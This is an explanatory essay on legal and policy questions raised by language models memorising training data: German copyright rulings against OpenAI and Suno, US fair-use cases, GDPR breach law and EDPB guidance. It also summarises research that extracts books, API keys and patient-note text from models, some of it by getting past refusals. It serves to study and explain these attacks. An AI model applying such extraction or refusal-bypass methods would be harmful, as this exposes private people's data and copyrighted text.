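The court in the Times case has not yet decided whether OpenAI's models are themselves copies of the articles they memorised. If they are, a developer may infringe copyright even if no user ever extracts the text. The Munich Regional Court reached that conclusion about song lyrics in November 2025, in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei".

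### Asking ChatGPT for the lyrics

According to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT in German what the lyrics of each song were, who had written them and how the chorus went. They then asked for the first and second verses. ChatGPT, which was using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, replied with altered versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

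Neither side disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, but they disagreed about what the outputs proved. GEMA said that the models had memorised the complete texts and that the alterations in the outputs came from randomness in decoding. OpenAI said that its models store no particular text, only patterns learned from the whole training set.

OpenAI also said that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts several times. In some tests, GEMA's lawyers had used a customised ChatGPT whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The objection resembles OpenAI's complaint that the Times had hacked its products, but GEMA's prompts were much plainer. The lawyers supplied a title and none of the lyrics, so the words could not have come from the prompts.

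The court held that it could establish memorisation by comparing a song's lyrics with the model's output from a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

### Copies in the weights and in the outputs

Under German law, a reproduction is a physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. The court found that the models' weights met this definition. GEMA did not have to identify a separate record of each song inside the model. According to the law firm CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, since the model could still produce recognisable lyrics.

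OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the exception to copying works to prepare the training data, but not to the training itself. A model that has memorised a lyric has kept the lyric itself, as well as anything it learned from analysing it.

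The court held that the outputs infringed too, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because it controlled how they were produced. It accepted that a user who provokes an output can take over that control, but not through simple prompts like GEMA's.

OpenAI's hacking argument might therefore still succeed in some cases. A German court might hold a user responsible for extracting a novel from Claude after 258 attempts to get past its refusals. It is less clear who would be responsible for outputs obtained by the Times's method. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help the developer only with the outputs, because the memorised text was already in the weights before the user prompted the model.

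### What OpenAI has to do

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose how much it copied and what it earned from doing so, and it owes GEMA damages. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may announce it in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at OpenAI's expense.

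The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA had argued that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights when it attributed garbled versions of their lyrics to them. In German law, these rights protect people against false attributions, among other things.

A filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but it would not satisfy the part of the order about the models. OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a model unlearn a particular text. GEMA replied that OpenAI could buy licences or train a new model on properly deduplicated data. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, OpenAI might also move the models abroad, since the order concerns storage on infrastructure in Germany.

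An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The German law professor Förster (2026) notes that some legal scholars agree with the ruling on memorisation. The blog TechnoLlama described parts of the court's reasoning as unconvincing and suggested that the European Union's highest court might eventually have to settle the matter.

### The English and German courts disagree

Days before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued among other things that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge disagreed and, in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, wrote that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on them.

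The two results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court was considering a different model, a different medium and different evidence. A model could contain a copy of a lyric that it reproduces on request without containing a copy of every photograph in its training data. But the English judge gave weight to how the model stores information, which the Munich court considered irrelevant. The English observation also concerns the typical training image, whereas memorisation is exceptional. Researchers have extracted some of Stable Diffusion's training images, though most left no extractable copy.

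The Munich court took the same view in July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. These files discard some detail to save space, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of it.

The evidence against Suno was weaker in one respect, because it doesn't show how often Suno copied a song. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes how GEMA's side entered the original lyrics of each song with its title and style, and got back recordings that copied the music. They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song and submitted the output that showed the copying most clearly. GEMA said that the other outputs infringed as well, so the outputs it didn't submit were not necessarily failures. The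 recordings are better evidence of memorisation than of frequency, because the prompts did not describe the melody or harmony.

GEMA also used security research against Suno. It argued that the company must have known about memorisation since the GPT-2 study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues at the latest. That study had warned about memorisation as a privacy risk.

### The American rulings of June 2025

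When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, no American court had decided whether a model's weights are a copy. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, but in both cases the authors who sued lacked evidence that the models produced substantial amounts of their text.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had placed filters between the models and the public. Alsup wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, it would have been a different case. Within three months, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they had to get past its refusals, so their result doesn't show that ordinary users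 were receiving copied books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to extract training data could not make Meta's Llama models produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, which suggests that the models had memorised little of those books. This is consistent with Lemley and Cooper's failure to extract *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case is named. Chhabria ruled for Meta but emphasised that the plaintiffs had not presented enough evidence of harm to their market.

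Earlier in the case, the authors had argued that Llama was itself an infringing derivative work, meaning an adaptation, because it could not function without information taken from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical". He rejected the idea that a model copies everything it learns from, but this doesn't settle whether a model that can recite a particular book holds a copy of it.

### Cooper and Grimmelmann: the model is the copy

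Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. They define a piece of training data as memorised if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. By this definition, memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation is only a symptom of it.

The American Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work by any method. People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object, either directly or with "the aid of a machine". A disk that holds the weights is a material object. If the model has memorised a book, then by definition someone can reproduce a substantial part of the book from that disk. So the disk contains a copy, regardless of who prompts the model or whether anyone does.

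Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote partly in response to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its models. The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked the newspaper's case by suggesting that it sue a toothpick company. He argued that if you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point, convert the length to binary and translate that into English, you can find any article you like.

The joke fails because the person measuring the toothpick must already know the article to choose the right point. Lemley and Cooper make a similar comparison with Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Hamlet* but will produce the play only if somebody types it in. Llama, however, needed only the opening words of the Harry Potter book to produce the rest, so most of the information must have come from the model.

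Another objection is that extraction reconstructs a text rather than retrieving it, as software can reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. Lemley and Cooper answer that a brain scan needs a separate system to draw the picture, while a language model itself generates the memorised text.

Calling the model a copy does not make its developer liable, because the copy could still be fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether it is, but they argue that developers share responsibility for memorisation because they choose the training data and training method. They add that a user's bad intentions are not what causes a book to be stored in the weights.

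The weak point in their argument is the word "possible". Llama has memorised some book passages that would take millions of years to appear in its output. If such a passage is long enough to be substantial, their definition might make the model a copy of it, although no reader will ever see the model produce it.

### Lemley and Cooper: a copy only if extraction is easy

Cooper's later article with Lemley reaches the narrower conclusion that courts are likely to decide the question by looking to the purpose of the law. Lemley and Cooper think the wording of the Copyright Act cannot settle it, because the Act contradicts itself. It says that fixing a work requires the author's authority, so read literally, no unauthorised copy could ever be a copy. Courts have ignored this problem.

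The Act requires the object to contain the work in a stable form, not merely to be able to generate it. A court once held that a garden was too changeable to count as fixed. Some video games create new planets as the player arrives at them, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would say the unvisited planets are already in the game. They find that whether a memorised book is more like a stored file or an unvisited planet depends on the book.

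- Llama 3.1 70B gives a probability above 95% to the correct next 50 tokens throughout the first Harry Potter book, and the same prompt yields the same text each time. A court would probably say that the model contains a copy, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for making one.
- *Sandman Slim* does not come out even after thousands of attempts. There is no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can tell.
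- Other books come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts with varying results. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model does not contain copies of these, only ingredients for them.

For the last group, they argue that if one output in 1,000 matches the book, nobody would say that the other 999 were already stored in the model, so it would be odd to say so about the one that matches. But they acknowledge that the matching passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million, which makes the match look less like an accident.

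How often a model reproduces a passage can depend on how the software chooses tokens. A passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be the most probable continuation of the prompt. If the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the passage will appear about once in 1,000 attempts. Beam search, which keeps track of several promising continuations and returns the most probable one it finds, may produce the passage every time. The weights are identical in both cases, so it is hard to see why they should contain a copy of the book for someone who uses beam search and not for someone who doesn't.

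Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying. They would prefer the law to ask whether a model generates infringing output, and to ignore copies that nobody sees. Congress could do this by amending the definition of a copy, but Lemley and Cooper worry that lobbying would make the law worse. Courts could also extend earlier rulings on streaming, which held that the video fragments a computer stores for a few seconds are not copies. The comparison is imperfect because a model's weights last much longer than those fragments.

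### When security decides a copyright question

If a model contains a copy only when extraction is easy, anything that makes extraction harder could help the developer in a copyright case. A court following Lemley and Cooper might find a copy of the Harry Potter book in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced most of it on request, but not in GPT-4.1, which refused thousands of times, even if both models had memorised the book equally well.

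Lemley and Cooper treat refusals and filters mainly as part of a separate defence, under which American courts excuse copying that is too trivial to matter, such as a painting appearing briefly in the background of a film. A memorised book that users cannot practically get out of a chatbot might also count as trivial. No court has yet applied this defence to a model, and according to a study Lemley and Cooper cite, it usually fails in other cases.

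It may also be hard to separate a model from its safeguards. A filter is separate software that checks the model's output, but developers train many refusals into the weights. If a court looked only at the weights, it might credit a developer for refusal training but not for a filter, although both keep the same text from the user.

A model's legal status could change while its weights stayed the same. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model holds a copy depends on the state of extraction research. A researcher who published a better attack might reveal a copy that the law had not previously recognised, and the company might then argue that a patch had made the copy inaccessible again. The 90 days of coordinated disclosure would therefore matter a great deal to a rights holder.

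This gives developers a good reason to resist extraction, which would also protect a patient note in the training data. But it rewards them more for hiding memorised text than for avoiding memorisation. Removing duplicates before training lowers the risk for everyone, including people whose data an attacker might extract by an unexpected method. Blocking a known attack is cheaper and might be enough to win the case. A company could also make extraction look harder than it is by closing the accounts of people who test for it.

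The Munich court's rule avoids some of these problems, but refusals could still make memorisation harder to prove. GEMA proved it by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics and comparing its output with the originals. If ChatGPT had refused, GEMA would have needed either access to the model's token probabilities or a more elaborate attack, which OpenAI could have called provocation.

### Open-weight models

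Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose beam search, prompt the model as often as their hardware allows and train away its refusals. If an open-weight model and a chatbot have memorised the same book, a court applying Lemley and Cooper's test is therefore more likely to find a copy in the open-weight model.

The consequences would also be worse for open-weight models. A company such as OpenAI keeps its models on servers it controls, but the developer of an open-weight model distributes the memorised books with the weights. Each download would create another copy, and a business that put the model on its own server could infringe too, unless fair use or another exception applied. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, because the way a developer distributes a model does not make it more harmful.

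A security engineer would disagree, at least about secrets, because nobody can withdraw a patient note once the weights that contain it are public. The argument is weaker for a novel that is already on sale.

The German rulings could create a similar problem for companies that only host somebody else's model. In the Suno case, where the service used servers in Germany, the court prohibited storing the songs in a model on German territory. By the same reasoning, a German company that installed Llama 3.1 70B might be holding an unlawful copy of the Harry Potter book, even if its staff used the model only to summarise invoices. No court has ruled on such a case. The company could not easily check what the model had memorised, because testing a model against all its training data is not computationally feasible.

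## European data protection: whether extracting personal data is a data breach

European data protection authorities face a question similar to the one the Munich court answered about song lyrics. If a model has memorised a private person's phone number, the authorities must decide whether the model holds personal data and whether a stranger who extracts the number has caused a data breach.

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. A controller must report a breach to its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the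 breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The phone number

A phone number that a stranger extracts from a chatbot together with its owner's name is personal data, even if it was once on a public web page. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* that publishing personal data does not change its legal status.

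Authorities disagree about whether a model contains the personal data it can output, but this may not decide whether extracting that data is a breach. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", and a chatbot that prints a name and phone number is processing them, whatever its weights contain.

It is harder to show a breach of security. The European Data Protection Board, which helps national authorities apply the law consistently, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that every personal data breach is a security incident. An organisation's own processing can break security principles without an outside attacker, so accidental regurgitation could count. But Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, stresses that processing data without a legal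 basis is an infringement but not necessarily a breach. A company that had no right to train on someone's personal data, and whose chatbot prints it while working as designed, may have broken the law without suffering a breach.

The case for a breach is fairly strong if the company had trained its chatbot to withhold private phone numbers and the stranger got around this, because a safeguard failed. No safeguard failed if the company had never tried to protect the number, which seems to favour careless companies. The GDPR partly corrects for this by requiring security measures that suit the risk. An authority can fine a company for lacking these measures, as well as for failing to report a breach.

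The disclosure was probably unauthorised, since permission to use a chatbot does not include permission to receive a private person's phone number. Disclosing a shop's number would be different, because its owner wants strangers to have it.

The EDPB says a controller might not need to report the disclosure of data that is already public, if the disclosure poses no likely risk to the person concerned. This is a weaker claim than the bug-bounty assumption that public data cannot leak, because the disclosure can still be a breach, and the controller must still keep a record of it. If a model discloses a phone number that is on a live web page, the company probably only has to keep that record. If the number's owner took the page down while hiding from a violent former partner, the disclosure could be dangerous and the company might have to warn her. The company may have no way of knowing which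 situation it is dealing with.

### Seventy-two hours and ninety days

The 72-hour notification period begins when the controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB allows a short investigation first. But if a third party accidentally receives someone's data and sends the controller proof, the period begins at once. A researcher's report that includes extracted phone numbers would be similar evidence.

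Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before they published their ChatGPT attack. If the leak had been a notifiable breach, OpenAI would have had to report it within days. The two periods are compatible, because a company can inform an authority without telling the public how the attack works. They conflict only when the risk is high, because the company must then describe the breach to the people affected without undue delay, possibly before it has fixed the flaw.

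The researchers had matched the passages to public collections of web text, but such collections can include pages that have since disappeared. A match therefore doesn't prove that a phone number was still public, which would have weakened any argument by OpenAI that the matches made a report unnecessary.

The report to the authority must also include, where possible, an estimate of how many people the breach affects. A company can count the records in a stolen database, but after an extraction it can count only the people named in the outputs it has seen. The model may have memorised details of many other people, and earlier users may have extracted those details without telling anyone.

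### Hamburg: models store no personal data

In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. The paper explains that models break text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". A model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", and that in other contexts "he" does, as in *Mühe*, German for "effort". The authority regards these as patterns in the language rather than information about anyone called Mia Müller. It contrasts them with IP addresses and exam answers, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person.

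This reasonably describes pairs of tokens, but a model predicts each token from all the text before it. A model that reproduces one person's full contact details, as GPT-2 did, has learned something about that person as well as about English.

The Hamburg authority also relies on a ruling that a person counts as identifiable only if they can be identified by lawful means that do not take disproportionate time, money or labour. It doubts that extraction meets this standard. It notes that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not their expertise, their working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It adds that deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

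The argument that extraction takes effort is fair for large-scale extraction, where the attacker must work out which of thousands of outputs are real. It is less convincing for a single phone number, which anyone can check by ringing it. Several ChatGPT users also came across memorised text by accident in 2023.

The point about legality means that the more clearly extraction is a crime, the stronger the argument that the model contains no personal data. This is odd because breach law is meant partly to protect against criminals, and the GDPR's definition of a breach explicitly includes unauthorised access.

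The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information holds that a company can keep a model on its server without processing personal data, and that nobody can demand that the company delete their details from the weights. On this view, a developer's unlawful training would not make it unlawful for another company to use the model. But the Commissioner applies the GDPR to a chatbot's output and advises organisations to add their own filters against extraction. This position leaves room to treat the output of a phone number as a breach.

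### Opinion 28/2024: extraction tests as evidence

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position because national authorities had none. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects any general rule that models are anonymous. The EDPB found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form, and that people can sometimes extract it. National authorities should therefore judge each model separately.

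A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it. The data protection authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any other information they might have. A model open to the public may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

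Under this test, memorised text that would take 30 million years to appear should not matter, because nobody is reasonably likely to extract it. A private phone number that appears after a few hundred cheap prompts would probably matter.

Under this test, extraction research becomes legal evidence. The EDPB cites both the GPT-2 and the ChatGPT studies, and lists regurgitation among the attacks a company might test for. It wants authorities to examine who tested the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results, along with the threat model behind the company's safeguards. If the company's records do not show that its measures worked, the authority may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no outsider has extracted anything.

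In the Munich copyright case, GEMA had to prove that OpenAI's models had memorised nine songs. A company that calls its model anonymous has to show that the model has not memorised the personal data of anyone in its training data. The low rate of copying that OpenAI reported in the Times case may be useful against a newspaper that claims lost sales, but an average does little to establish anonymity. The claim would fail if one private person's phone number were extracted by reasonable means, so the authority needs the worst-case experiments that security researchers run.

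Passing such tests does not settle the matter permanently, because the EDPB treats success against known attacks as evidence of resistance only to those attacks and expects authorities to take account of new technology. Filters on a chatbot's output also have limited value, because they may not stop someone with direct access to the model, which every user of an open-weight model has.

If a company's own staff extract somebody's phone number from a model during an authorised test, they have probably not caused a data breach, but they have shown that the model is not anonymous. That evidence may count against the company, which gives it a reason to avoid testing. The opinion weakens this reason because a lack of testing can also count against the company.

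Anonymity also matters when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects another company that deploys it to have checked how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use. Under Hamburg's position, no deployer would need to make this check.

### Nolte and Desfontaines: models as personal data

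Nolte and colleagues argue that a model is itself personal data if someone could reasonably extract personal data from it. In reply to Hamburg, they say the format of the information is irrelevant, since a JPEG or an MP3 can be personal data even though nobody can read the file unaided. The Munich court used the same comparison in the Suno case. The Danish data protection authority had likened models to statistical reports, which are not personal data. Nolte and colleagues answer that nobody can type a person's name into a statistical report and get their details back. They add that information can identify someone even if part of it is wrong.

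They also ran an experiment on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model. It completed a sentence about the last name of the American president with "Trump", and they edited its weights so that it answered "Macron". They chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less famous. They take the result as proof that the model stores personal data. It shows that the model stores a fact about a person, but that fact is all over the web, so the result is weak evidence that the model would store a phone number from one old page. The experiment is more informative about deletion, because the edited model still answered "Trump" when they reworded the question.

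If Nolte and colleagues are right, anyone who uploads or downloads such a model needs a legal basis. They also think it would likely be a data breach if a controller passed on a model without a legal basis and someone then recovered personal data from it. That would make releasing an open-weight model much riskier for its developer. Their view of breaches fits Helbing's distinction only if recovering the data counts as a security incident, since an unlawful transfer is not a breach by itself.

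After the EDPB's opinion, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, held a public consultation on personal data in AI models. Its eight questions included when a language model could count as anonymous, and whether answering a prompt involves processing the personal data in the weights even if the answer contains none.

In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues that there are "no realistic circumstances" in which a model trained on most of the web is anonymous. He also thinks that every prompt processes the personal data inside the model. He argues that developers can't just remove this data before training, because a computer often can't determine from the text whether a number belongs to a company or a private individual.

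The BfDI also asked what percentage of training data models memorise. Desfontaines considers this the wrong measure of risk. Failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million at risk, and some would suffer far more than others. He wants human experts to attack models, because developers can easily tune a model to pass an automated test. Using human experts is consistent with the EDPB's warning about known attacks, though it would make testing slower and more expensive.

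He mainly advises regulators to treat language models as databases that contain personal data by default, and to enforce the existing law. That would settle whether the phone number is in the model, but it could make a breach harder to establish. If a chatbot is a database built partly to answer questions about people, it may be working as intended when it prints somebody's number on request. The number's owner could still complain that the company had no right to process it, but that complaint does not trigger the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach.

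An erasure request might change this. Desfontaines suggests that companies train a model to act as if a person who has asked for erasure had never been in the training data. The person's number might remain in the weights, but a stranger who then extracted it would have bypassed a measure the company had put in place to protect that person.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data that could be used to identify someone would no longer necessarily have counted as personal. The change would probably have made little difference to a name and phone number, which identify a person to almost anyone. But it might have helped a company that merely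 hosts a model and has no practical way of finding out whose data the model has memorised.

The EDPB and national governments opposed the change. On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed a common position in the Council of the EU. They would keep the existing definition but clarify when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They could not begin negotiations with the European Parliament until it had agreed its own position.

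The rules on reporting breaches look more likely to change. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach is likely to create a high risk. The EDPB supports both changes, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council also favours longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report. In early November, however, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted that no obligation had yet changed. Under a high-risk threshold, companies would probably still report an extracted patient note to the authorities, but they would report few extracted phone numbers.

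### American breach laws

Every American state has its own breach law, and these laws usually list the kinds of information they protect. California's applies when someone acquires computerised data without authority and compromises the security of personal information. The law defines personal information as a person's name combined with a listed item, such as a Social Security number or medical information, or a username or email address combined with a password. A name and phone number do not qualify, so a company would not have to notify the owner of an extracted number, even if its security had failed badly.

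California also exempts information that the public can lawfully get from government records, as do many other states. Utah's exemption also covers information in widely distributed media. California's exemption is narrower than the one in Google's bug-bounty criteria, which exclude public data. For example, a Social Security number that a thief posted on a forum is public in the ordinary sense, but it did not lawfully come from a government record.

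An American company can therefore often decide whether to report by checking a list of data types. A European controller has to assess the risk to the person, which takes longer but could protect someone in hiding whose phone number is exposed, even if no list includes phone numbers.

### The AI Act's separate articles

The EU's AI Act deals with confidentiality and copyright in separate articles, neither of which mentions memorisation. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to have appropriate protection against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data.

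The copyright duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a separate amendment, already law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

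A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also treats regurgitation as a copyright problem. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training text. An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 15 of the Act would not cover a phone number extracted from it. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not specify whether this includes preventing users from obtaining memorised text.

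The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an extraction can fall under both laws. If a stranger extracted a patient's note from a hospital's diagnostic system, the hospital would probably have to report the extraction within 72 hours under the present rules. From August 2028, the system's developer might also have to show what it had done to prevent such an attack.

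## Passwords, medical records and trade secrets: extraction of confidential data

Extracting text that a hospital or company tries to keep confidential is closer to an ordinary security breach than extracting a song lyric is. Researchers have recovered access keys and medical diagnoses from language models in experiments, but there is no well-documented case of a criminal doing so.

### Keys to other systems

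Programs often identify themselves to online services with an API key, a long random string sent with each request. The service treats whoever sends the key as the account's owner. A thief with a working key to a company's mailing-list service might download its customers' addresses and send them fraudulent emails in the company's name. This would be unauthorised access even on a narrow reading of the anti-hacking laws, although the thief would be breaking into the mailing-list service, not the chatbot.

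Programmers are supposed to store keys separately from their code, but many leave them in code that they publish. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested whether two commercial coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, had memorised such keys. The researchers took public code files, removed the keys and had the assistants fill the gaps. From 900 prompts, Copilot produced 2,702 strings that looked like keys and CodeWhisperer produced 129. The researchers found 200 of Copilot's strings and 18 of CodeWhisperer's on GitHub. They tried only the types of key that open a test environment. Two worked, and both were sample keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company.

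Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, recovered more keys from five open-weight coding models. They gave each model a few lines of code leading up to a key, along with the opening characters that all keys of that type share, and blocked characters that such a key cannot contain. With 1,200 prompts per model, they obtained 1,076 keys that they classed as real because the service accepted them or they appeared on GitHub. They don't report how many still worked. The most common type was a Stripe test key, which cannot move real money.

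Nie and colleagues also found a way to tell memorised keys from invented ones. From about the tenth token on, the model usually gave each token of a memorised key a probability above 0.9, while the probabilities for invented keys stayed scattered. Anyone running an open-weight model can see these probabilities, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked only with the text that models returned. They report extracting six keys from three recent systems: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six were on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to use the keys, so they don't know whether they worked.

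Finding an extracted key on GitHub is good evidence that the model memorised it, but does little to show harm, because a thief could have found the key with the same search. Extracting a key would be more dangerous if its owner had deleted it from the web without cancelling it. Some of the 1,076 keys may have been deleted yet still active, but Nie and colleagues do not count these separately.

The data that developers collect contains working keys. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security scanned 2.67 billion web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, and found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked. The title overstates the evidence, since Leon could not see DeepSeek's own training data. The archive also dates from December 2024, the month DeepSeek released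 its V3 model, so it was probably too late for that model's training, although earlier archives may have held many of the same keys.

Of these keys, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key, for a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times. A model is more likely to memorise a key that is repeated, but such a key is also easier to find without a model.

Leon's company could not realistically contact about 12,000 website owners, so it worked with the services whose customers were most affected to revoke or replace several thousand keys. Once a service revokes a key, every copy becomes useless, including any copy in a model's weights. This works without retraining, even for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. But someone has to know that the key leaked, and a programmer who deleted a page years ago may not realise that Common Crawl had already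 saved it.

### Models trained on patient records

A patient can't revoke a leaked diagnosis the way they could a leaked password. When Carlini warned about hospitals, he assumed that a model trained on medical records would repeat them. Recent experiments suggest that whether it does depends heavily on what the attacker already knows about the patient.

Asking a model directly for the records does not seem to work. In *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told fine-tuned clinical models to repeat questions from their training data, and the models reproduced none word for word. When given a long opening, the models completed roughly 10% to 65% of the questions exactly. They also did this for questions that were not in their training data, so they were probably predicting the text rather than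 reproducing memorized text.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that models can memorise personal details that appear only in the input text used for fine-tuning, and never in the answers they are trained to give. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only to sort records by diagnosis, the model might still store patients' names in its weights. However, the main test prompts the model with the exact words that came before the personal detail, which an outsider would rarely have.

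*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers who know less. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes identified the patients, all of whom had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or procedures: HIV, abortion, depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers then gave the model a few facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

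A model can sometimes guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. To allow for this, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on patients outside the training data, matched by age, sex and number of notes. They scored how well the model's notes separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

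| What the attacker knows | Score for abortion | Score for HIV | Average gain from being in the training data, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, the name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

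The appointment details in the last row include nothing about the patient's health, but 95.9% of the notes the model wrote from them contained at least one passage of 30 tokens or more from the patient's own records. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different records, so the details of one visit led the model to reproduce text from others.

Billing staff know these appointment details, as does anyone who sees a reminder on the kitchen table. Billing staff may be able to look up the diagnosis anyway, but a patient's partner or parents usually can't. The model might reveal an abortion to them by reproducing memorized information that was never on the web.

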